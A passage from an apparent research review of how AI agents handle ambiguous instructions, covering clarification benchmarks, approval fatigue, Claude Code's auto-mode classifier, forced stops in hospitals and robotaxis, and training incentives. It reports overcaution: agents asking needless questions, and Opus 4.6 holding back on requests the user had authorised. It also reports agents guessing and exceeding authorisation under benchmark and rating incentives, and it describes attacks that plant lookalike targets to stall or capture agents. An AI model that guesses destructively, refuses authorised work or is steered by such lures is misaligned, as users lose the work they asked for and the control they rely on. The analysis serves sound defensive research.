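| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Context includes what a task concerns and where to find it, so ambiguous context is the closest match to a duplicated target. Agents seldom asked about it. Their questions addressed only 13% of the failures that complete instructions would have prevented, compared with 37% when the goal was missing. An agent with two plausible data sources can pick one and continue, whereas an agent with no stated goal can do little until somebody answers.

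When the user hadn't mentioned a rule, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the rule every time. Most had no reason to suspect there was anything to ask about. Users can prevent this failure more easily than agents can, by saying at the start which data or systems are off limits.

The estimates are generous because they assume that a question about one detail recovers the complete instructions. They still show how a test in which questions go unanswered can favour guessing. Questions appeared in 26.6% of the NullClaw harness's runs with unclear tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind Codex in the observed results but 6.4 points ahead in the estimates.

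### Tasks with several gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put between three and five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, which supplied a missing detail only if the question was about that detail. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Success again means at least one correct result in three attempts:

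| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when the agent must ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
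| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

These success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Opus has a 61.2% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of resolving all four at least once in three attempts is about 36%, close to the 39.3% it achieved on database tasks. An instruction with only one unclear target is much easier to resolve.

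Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, with 27.7% across both types of task. That is about three points more than Opus 4.6, and the margins of error overlap.

A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), tested the tasks in commercial harnesses. The agents made little use of the question tools built into these harnesses, some of which discourage questions once the agent has started coding. Adding a second question tool and firm instructions to ask raised the success rate of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 7% to 53%. Similar instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code only from 3% to 12%.

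Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. That rule suits a benchmark designed so that the answers aren't in the code. In ordinary work, it would lead an agent to ask about things it could look up.

### What unnecessary questions cost

An agent over-asks when the answer is already available or wouldn't change its action enough to matter. The user loses time and has to do part of a job they had handed over. After enough of these questions, they may start answering carelessly, even when the agent needs the answer.

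One LHAW task asks for a spreadsheet with sky-blue headers and gives the exact colour code, the file's name and its folder. If the colour code were missing, the agent would have good reason to ask for it. But if the agent asks where to save the result, the user has to repeat what the instructions already state. Similarly, an agent looking for the old preview database shouldn't ask which server to search if it has access to only one.

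Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts in which agents asked something. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models, and too little about the details that mattered in 21%. An agent can ask many questions and still miss the important one. These are one model's judgements, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

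HiL-Bench tests relevance more strictly. About three-quarters of Opus 4.6's questions on programming tasks were not about the planned gaps. The simulated person rejected all of these questions, though a real user might have welcomed some of them.

### Specific questions, asked after looking

In the instructions for their reviewing model, Pu and colleagues give "What file?" as an example of a vague question. They improve it by naming the April and May attendance files and asking which one to use, so the user can answer with one word.

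The most common fault in the agents' questions was bundling several into one message, which makes it easy for the user to answer only some of them. But three separate interruptions may be worse for the user than one message with three short, numbered questions. LHAW can't be used to compare the two, because interruptions don't distract its simulated user.

It helps to ask before work starts to depend on a guess, but an agent can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 database tasks without letting it look at the databases, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. Many gaps became apparent only once the agent saw the data, so the best time to ask is usually after reading and before changing anything.

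In one AM-Bench run, for example, an agent had to set up permissions for a shared folder, but its instructions didn't say what the result should be. It read the permissions policy, then asked which configuration the user wanted, and created nothing in the meantime.

Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A final reward depended on the share of gaps it found. The trained model found more gaps and asked a higher proportion of relevant questions. Training on either of the two types of task also improved its performance on the other.

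### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on how people respond to frequent interruptions concerns permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate and describes *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026.

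Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. If seven of every 100 proposed actions are bad, a careful user rejects those seven and approves 93%. A user who rejects seven at random also approves 93%, but lets through six or seven of the bad ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which actions were bad.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

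This is strong evidence of inattention, with some reservations. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Some of the decline may also reflect a change in who was still being tested, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. And Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product.

People do object to other kinds of request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command, and they see plans less often. The plans may also be wrong more often than the commands.

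None of these figures measures how people answer clarifying questions. A user can't answer "Which of these three databases do you mean?" with a habitual yes, but they could fall into the habit of picking the first option, especially if the agent always lists its own guess first.

### Auto mode

Anthropic used the 93% figure to argue for auto mode, in which a second model takes over most approvals. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the feature's introduction as a research preview in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

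Claude Code can read files and edit code inside the project without approval. For riskier actions, a fast filter stops any that might be dangerous, and a slower check reviews those. If that check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In the later study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

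Auto mode also applies to some requests with unclear targets. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the user hadn't named that job and it might have belonged to somebody else. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

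But as Anthropic first described it, the system sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withheld the commands' output so that hostile text in a file or web page couldn't influence the system. If an agent tries to delete `preview_march`, the system, like the database server, can't tell whether the user's description matched one database or three. It may block a deletion the user clearly wanted, or allow one that was the agent's guess. Anthropic has since let the system see the state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. Showing it the list of databases before a deletion would be a similar fix.

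## Harm from stopping in urgent tasks and under deliberate obstruction

An agent that stops before deleting an old preview database usually does little harm, because the database will still be there when the user replies. Other situations get worse while the agent waits. If a disk is full and customers can't place orders, the company loses sales every minute. The delay term in the earlier cost rule measures this loss. A stopped agent can also block other people's work, for instance by holding a lock on a file they need. And someone who wants a task to fail can more easily obstruct an agent that stops readily.

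The best-documented examples come from hospital software and driverless cars.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering systems warn clinicians about the combination, but clinicians see so many warnings that they often override them. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger alert in a randomised trial published in 2010.

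Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes a soft stop, which only warns the clinician, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Strom's team used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient workaround. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past the stop by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by telephoning the pharmacist.

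The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. They counted a response as desired if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had set off the alert.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

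The alert changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early because of treatment delays in the alert group. Two patients who needed the antibiotic immediately and two who needed warfarin had to wait for their drugs. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but the researchers called the delays clinically important.

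At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more. There was about one serious delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the alert did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled.

The trial's main measure couldn't have revealed the delays, because it counted a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. Strom's team found them because the ethics board had insisted on monitoring for harm. The board had originally worried about the group without the alert, since it thought the alert was so clearly beneficial that withholding it might be unethical. A developer who counts only the wrong deletions an agent avoids could likewise miss the harm the agent causes by stopping.

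The clinicians named both drugs exactly, so this tested forced stops without any ambiguity about what they wanted. The closest equivalent for an agent is a check in the harness that blocks an action and offers a slow way to get it approved.

Most alerts seem to do more good than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. For patient outcomes, one exception besides Strom's trial was an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Infections rose after it was introduced.

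Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count an alert as a hard stop even if a third party can override it. With such an alert, the patient's wait depends on how quickly the third party answers, and that person may have many other requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a surge of requests, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited for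 replies.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

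According to city records set out in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came from the public, and the agency says the effects of the cars and the power cut are hard to separate. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new rides didn't immediately clear the streets.

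The cars were checking whether it was safe to proceed, not where their passengers wanted to go. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would call this a verification gap. But a car waiting for that confirmation and an agent waiting to hear which database the user meant both depend on a person being free to answer.

### When many agents ask at once

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at a dark signal, but when hundreds of cars ask at once, the people answering can't keep up.

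Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes a minute, so they can handle 600 an hour. If 829 cars each ask once every two hours, about 415 requests arrive per hour and few cars wait long. If each car asks once an hour, the staff fall behind. When requests arrive at a rate A, the staff can answer them at a rate C, and the overload has lasted h hours, a new request has to wait about

(A − C)h / C

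After one hour, the wait is (829 − 600) / 600 = 0.38 hours, or 23 minutes. The cars are asking only twice as often as before, but the wait has grown from almost nothing to longer than most taxi rides.

The staffing in this example is invented. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Even if all 70 were on duty at once, each would be responsible for about 43 cars.

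An agent that learns on ordinary days how long answers take will underestimate the wait on the days when delay matters most, because an event that makes one agent unsure often makes others unsure too, and their questions form a queue. Each question also delays everyone behind it in that queue. If ten people are answering, one extra question that takes a minute delays each of 200 waiting cars by six seconds, or 20 minutes in total. An agent that considers only its own user's time will therefore ask too often when the queue is long.

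In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests for help could make Waymo's delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't act on an answer until the car in front moves, so answering requests in the order they arrive may not free any cars. AI agents that share files can block each other in the same way.

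Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars. After the power cut, it added internal alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said cars that receive notice of a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that are out, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

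This works well when many agents have the same question, because one answer replaces hundreds. A company could do the same if it renamed its databases overnight and 50 agents could no longer find their targets. But a wrong answer also reaches every agent. The approach also covers only events that somebody has prepared for, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

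Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help with any surge, including an unforeseen one, but a company has to pay them even on days when they aren't needed.

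### Stopping an agent on purpose

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and stayed where it was until somebody took the cone off. The activists could therefore immobilise a car without access to its software.

An agent that acts only when exactly one thing fits the user's description has a similar weakness. Anyone who can add a second matching object, or hide or rename the first, can stop it. Suppose a colleague wants to keep `preview_march` but has no authority to overrule the user who asked for its deletion. If the colleague can create databases, they can block the deletion anyway by adding another old-looking preview database, which leaves the agent unable to tell which one the user meant.

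That veto is a nuisance when the task can wait, but it is more serious when the other person wants the delay. For example, a security team might tell an agent to suspend an account that an intruder is using, when the intruder has also set up a second account that fits the same description. If the agent stops to ask which account the team means, the intruder keeps their access until the team answers.

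An agent that guesses is harder to stop but easier to capture, since somebody can plant a lookalike for it to choose:

| What the other person does | Agent that requires one match | Agent that picks the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a lookalike | Stops or asks | May act on the lookalike |
| Hides the real target | Reports that nothing fits | May act on the nearest remaining object |
| Hides the real target and adds a lookalike | Acts on the lookalike | Acts on the lookalike |

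The last row shows that requiring one match is not complete protection, because a planted object can be the only match.

Deliberate lookalikes also make the agent's probabilities unreliable. An agent may be right 80% of the time when duplicates arise by accident. But someone who knows how the user describes a supplier can create a false record that fits the description better than the real one, and the agent may then be wrong nearly every time. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because a planted record is unlike the calibration cases. If the agent asks, a user who knows which bank the supplier uses can still choose the right record.

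For a payment, capture is usually the greater danger, because the company may never recover money it has sent to a thief, while a stop might delay the real supplier's payment by a day. For the intruder's account, delay may be worse than a mistake. The agent can suspend both accounts at once, tell the security team, and restore the innocent one later, since a suspension is easy to reverse and an hour without access does most people little harm.

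Obstruction can also lead to capture. If somebody keeps adding lookalikes, the user has to answer one question after another and may eventually pick the first option without reading the rest, much as people click through frequent permission prompts and drug alerts.

### Research on denial of service

A *denial of service* attack makes a system unavailable, without necessarily breaking into it. Research on these attacks against agents covers slowing them down as well as stopping them. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent spend far more effort on a task than it needs. In its tests, shopping, email and operating-system agents took roughly ten times as long but completed the tasks about as accurately as before.

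Li and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks that make an agent stop early. In their framework, denial through early failure "constitutes a defense success" because a stopped agent no longer wastes computing power. That is reasonable for a study of wasted computing power, but when a security team is waiting for an agent to suspend an account, an early stop is itself a denial of service. Results scored this way don't measure how often an attacker could cause one.

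Li and colleagues discuss defences that include limits on how much reasoning an agent may do. They find that such defences involve trade-offs with harder legitimate tasks and don't remove the threat completely. An agent that reaches such a limit usually stops, so a developer who uses one to prevent endless work may make the agent easier to halt.

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) list denial of service as one of six aims an attacker might have. They tested 34 language models using attacks drawn from a collection of 194,331 and found that models with stronger reasoning were more secure. This result covers several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether better reasoning makes a model harder to halt.

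Neither paper's main results separately measure forced clarification, where an attacker makes an agent ask a question it would not otherwise need to ask. A direct test would plant duplicate objects in ordinary tasks, then measure how often the agent asked, how long the work stopped and how often the user chose the planted object. Without such figures, the size of the problem for current agents is unclear.

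### Limiting the damage from a stop

Unique identifiers are the simplest protection against lookalikes. If the user gives a database's exact identifier, the agent won't confuse it with another database that has a similar name. But people rarely remember identifiers, and a mistake can go unnoticed when the target is shown only as a string of letters and numbers, as happened when an agent deleted PocketOS's storage. It is better for the agent to match the user's description to an identifier when the task is first given, show the user both the identifier and a readable label, and use that identifier for the rest of the job. Nothing added later can then change the target. This doesn't help if the lookalike was there from the start, or if somebody removes the real target.

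The agent could handle some of those cases by counting only databases listed in a register that a few administrators can edit. It would then ignore the lookalike that the colleague added, which isn't listed. If the register lists an old preview database that the agent can't find on the server, somebody may have moved or hidden it, so the agent shouldn't report that the job is already done. But registers go out of date, and an agent that relies too heavily on one will overlook a real database that nobody has entered.

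Neither measure helps when the agent has a good reason to stop and the person who could answer is busy. In that case, the agent needs a time limit and a safe action to take when it expires. Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help should either keep driving safely or reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, rather than pause in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He has been pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as such a condition.

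The agent's actions while it waits can matter more than the length of the time limit. In the earlier example of the full disk, moving old logs first lets the agent wait ten times as long before guessing becomes the better choice. The user's silence is also evidence about how long a reply will take. If the user normally replies within five minutes and half an hour has passed, the agent should expect a much longer wait than it did at the start.

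The fallback shouldn't be to act on the best guess when the action is permanent. Otherwise, an attacker who had planted a lookalike account would only need to keep the user busy until the time limit expired. A good fallback, such as suspending both accounts or making a backup, would do little harm even if an attacker triggered it on purpose.

Sometimes no fallback is safe. Taking both drugs or going without one of them may harm a patient, so the hospital needs a quick way to reach someone who can decide. California has adopted this approach for driverless cars. KQED reports that, from July 2026, a state law requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

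Limits on repeated questions protect the people who answer them, but an attacker can use these limits against the user. If an agent may ask only three questions before it has to guess, an attacker can use them up with harmless duplicates and then plant the one that matters. An agent that reaches its limit should set the task aside and report the unusual number of matches, which may be a sign of tampering. Combining identical questions and answering the most urgent first is also better than giving every agent the same allowance, because a question about a car blocking an ambulance shouldn't have to wait behind one about a parked car.

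If the agent sets aside only the unclear deletion and continues the rest of the clean-up, someone who plants a duplicate delays one step instead of the whole job. This helps less when something else depends on that step. If the user needs the space the deletion would free to install an update that night, the update will fail even if the agent finishes everything else.

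## How training and users reward guessing

Some agents notice that an instruction is unclear and act on it anyway. One explanation is that, in training and testing, an agent gets credit for a finished task when it guesses correctly but may get none for asking a sensible question. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive to proceed without justification *compliance bias*.

*When an AI Agent's Goal Is Ambiguous* traces agents' guessing to training on human preferences, benchmarks that score only completed tasks, and product measures such as completion rate. The evidence for all three comes from other people's studies. The paper's own test of 144 requests, described earlier, measured how agents behave but not why.

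The test results also fit their explanation only partly. Llama 3.1 8B behaved as compliance bias would predict, but Claude Opus 4.6 held back on most of the requests that the user had fully authorised. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count this as an opposite form of the same bias, but holding back after getting approval is hardly evidence of an incentive to proceed. Llama's readiness to act may also be due as much to the words "Do not delay" in the baseline prompt as to training. AgentAbstain found that agents are better at acting than at abstaining, but that finding doesn't identify a cause either.

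### When a wrong answer and a question both score zero

Suppose an agent's best guess about which database to delete is right 40% of the time, and a benchmark gives 1 point for deleting the right database and 0 for anything else, including asking a question.

Guessing: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

Asking: 0

Guessing wins here, and would still win if the guess were right only 1% of the time. Now suppose the benchmark deducts k points for a wrong deletion. Guessing is then worth 0.4 − 0.6k, which falls below zero when k is more than 2/3. In general, if the guess is right with probability p, asking scores better when the penalty is more than p / (1 − p):

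| Chance that the guess is right | Penalty above which asking scores better |
|---|---|
| 33% (three equally likely databases) | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 98% | 49 |

The last row matches the earlier case of a permanent deletion, where the agent needed to be more than 98% sure before acting. A benchmark would have to deduct 49 points for a wrong deletion to encourage that much caution.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to explain why models answer factual questions when they are unsure. Most popular benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a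 mistake. With t at 40%, this gives the penalty of 2/3 from the example.

A question differs from "I don't know" because the answer may let the agent finish the task. If the benchmark includes a simulated user who replies, an agent that asks might succeed 75% of the time and lose 0.05 points for the interruption. Asking would then score 0.70 on average, compared with 0.40 for guessing, even with no penalty for mistakes.

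LHAW and HiL-Bench allow repeated attempts, which favours guessing. If an agent gets three independent guesses and needs only one to succeed, a 40% chance of guessing right becomes a 78% chance of passing (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78). On a real server, a wrong first guess may delete data permanently.

### What agent benchmarks count

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's evidence is strongest on benchmarks, because anyone can inspect the scoring rules. AgentBench's database tasks compare the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses steps for checking may run out. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

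Some scoring flaws, however, reward inaction. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, and beat GPT-4o.

A benchmark affects how a model behaves only if developers train on similar scores or use them to choose between versions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a model guesses in five of ten attempts and asks a question in the other five. If two guesses are right and score 1, and everything else scores 0, the overall average is 0.2. The guesses average 0.4 and the questions 0, so training pushes the model towards guessing even though most of its guesses were wrong.

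Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want benchmark designers to use paired tasks, much as AgentAbstain does, and to report how often agents name the specific problem when they pause. Under the baseline prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 named it in about 96% of its pauses and Llama 3.1 8B in 49%. A score that counts only pauses would not show this difference.

### Raters who see one reply

Human preferences can create the same incentive without any benchmark. Suppose a user asks when a company moved its headquarters, the company has moved twice, and raters are comparing possible replies. Giving the date of the latest move satisfies every rater who had that move in mind, while asking which move the user means satisfies none of them, because they never see the answer that would follow.

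According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, raters tend to prefer confident replies that complete the task, and models learn this preference. They cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that models trained on human preferences tailor their answers to what the user seems to want, even when that means making unsupported claims. The same training plausibly favours guesses over questions. But agreeing with a user is different from guessing what they meant, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian offer no data on how raters choose between a guess and a question.

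Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested a remedy in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that the usual preference labels discourage clarifying questions because raters judge a reply only by the conversation before it. So they simulated the conversation after it, using factual questions with several recorded meanings. For each meaning, a simulated user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. They based the preference label on how well these answers matched what each user wanted.

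Models trained on these labels did 5% better than models trained on ordinary labels at recovering the answers to the different meanings, and were 3% more accurate at recognizing when a question was necessary. The gains are modest, but they come from changing how the replies were judged, which supports the suspicion about ordinary labels.

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues took conversations between people and had models write some of the turns. The models tried to establish a shared understanding, for example by asking what someone meant, less often than the people had. Training on preference data made such attempts even rarer, which is more direct evidence about training than anything in the account of compliance bias.

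A later study by Shaikh and colleagues, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), used logs of real conversations. It found that models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification and about a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Part of this gap may arise because people bring different requests to a chatbot than to another person.

### Whether users teach agents to guess

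After training, product metrics add to the pressure to guess. An agent that asks more questions takes more turns and may appear to complete fewer tasks, even if its questions were necessary. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that this friction shows up at once, while the harm from an unauthorised action often appears later, when people may blame something else. A product team that tracks only completion and speed would therefore tend to make the agent ask fewer questions. This prediction is reasonable, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have no data from deployed products to test it.

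A stronger claim is that users train agents to guess by rating clarifying questions poorly, abandoning chats and telling agents never to ask. The evidence differs for each of these behaviors.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept this behaviour in check. The episode shows that training on ratings can change how a model treats people, but it involved flattery. It is still conjecture that users rate questions lower than guesses and that models have learned this from them. The timing of ratings makes it plausible, since a user who reads "I've deleted the old preview database" may rate the reply highly long before discovering that the agent deleted the wrong one.

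An abandoned chat is harder to interpret, because the user may have left annoyed by a question or may already have had what they needed. The idea that developers train on abandoned chats in a way that discourages questions is also conjecture. A developer who rewarded longer conversations might encourage questions, because a question prompts another message.

Instructions never to ask take effect immediately, without training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a third fewer questions in LHAW when its prompt described the user as very busy. If a developer trained later models on sessions with such instructions, those models might learn to ask less, but perhaps only when instructed to.

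### Rewarding the right questions

If training can discourage questions, training with a different reward should be able to encourage them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model both for asking at the right time and for asking something useful.

One of their examples uses a table of a company's operating loss carryforward for 2018 and 2019. The user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" but meant the 2019 figure. A model prompted to ask for clarification asked for "more context", received the same request again, and gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

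Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts each query five times and may ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is with the reply and without it. The information gain is log P(correct answer, with reply) − log P(correct answer, without reply).
3. The question earns 0.3 times this gain, within set limits. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the question earns 0.33.
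4. The final answer earns up to 1 point for its overlap with the correct answer.
5. The whole attempt earns a bonus or a penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous.
6. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

These are the bonuses and penalties in the fifth step:

| | The model asks | The model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

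Li and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They also removed each reward in turn:

| Rewards used, besides the one for the final answer | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
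| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The model mainly learned when to ask from the bonus, and the information gain improved what it asked. The model in the last row could get replies to its questions and earned credit for a correct answer, yet it still seldom asked, which complicates the earlier argument about scoring. It had asked no questions on PACIFIC before reinforcement learning, so it probably had few successful questions to learn from. A benchmark that provides replies to questions may therefore measure asking fairly without training a model to ask.

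CIGAsk also produced many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so at the rates above, 1,000 queries would lead to about 140 questions about ambiguous queries and 218 about clear ones. With neither reward, the numbers would be 14 and 29. The same method produced far fewer needless questions with a different model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

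The method needs every training query labeled as ambiguous or clear, and a simulated user that answers well. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much weaker simulated user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight cases, only one of the weaker simulated user's replies matched the intended meaning. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

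### Information about the user's goal

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model, the clarifier, without needing ambiguity labels. It works alongside an agent in a version of τ-Bench with vague requests. Each time the agent uses a tool, the clarifier looks at the result and decides whether to ask the user a question.

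Its reward is Bayesian in the sense that it measures how far an answer shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal, which is known during training:

reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − the same average before the question

The average is over the words and word fragments in a written statement of the goal, so longer goals don't produce larger rewards. If the clarifier asks nothing, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. A question that brings in distracting material can make the true goal look less likely, which makes the reward negative. Needless questions therefore tend to get a lower reward than asking nothing, and no one has to label the request as clear.

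This works only if the clarifier has to ask good questions to get information from the simulated user. If the user revealed the whole goal in reply to any question, a vague "Can you tell me more?" would get as much reward as a precise question. Deng and colleagues therefore had the user reveal details only when the question was specific and relevant.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. With one of these agents, the clarifier intervened 4.2 times per task before training and 1.3 times after, so the improvement didn't come from asking more often. But the test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the empty agent scored 38% on the same benchmark, τ-Bench, so small differences should be read with caution.

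Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier with a language model judging the quality of its questions. It did as well on the retail tasks, but success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% with no clarifier, so a question can look good to a judge without helping. As the maximum number of questions increased, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell.

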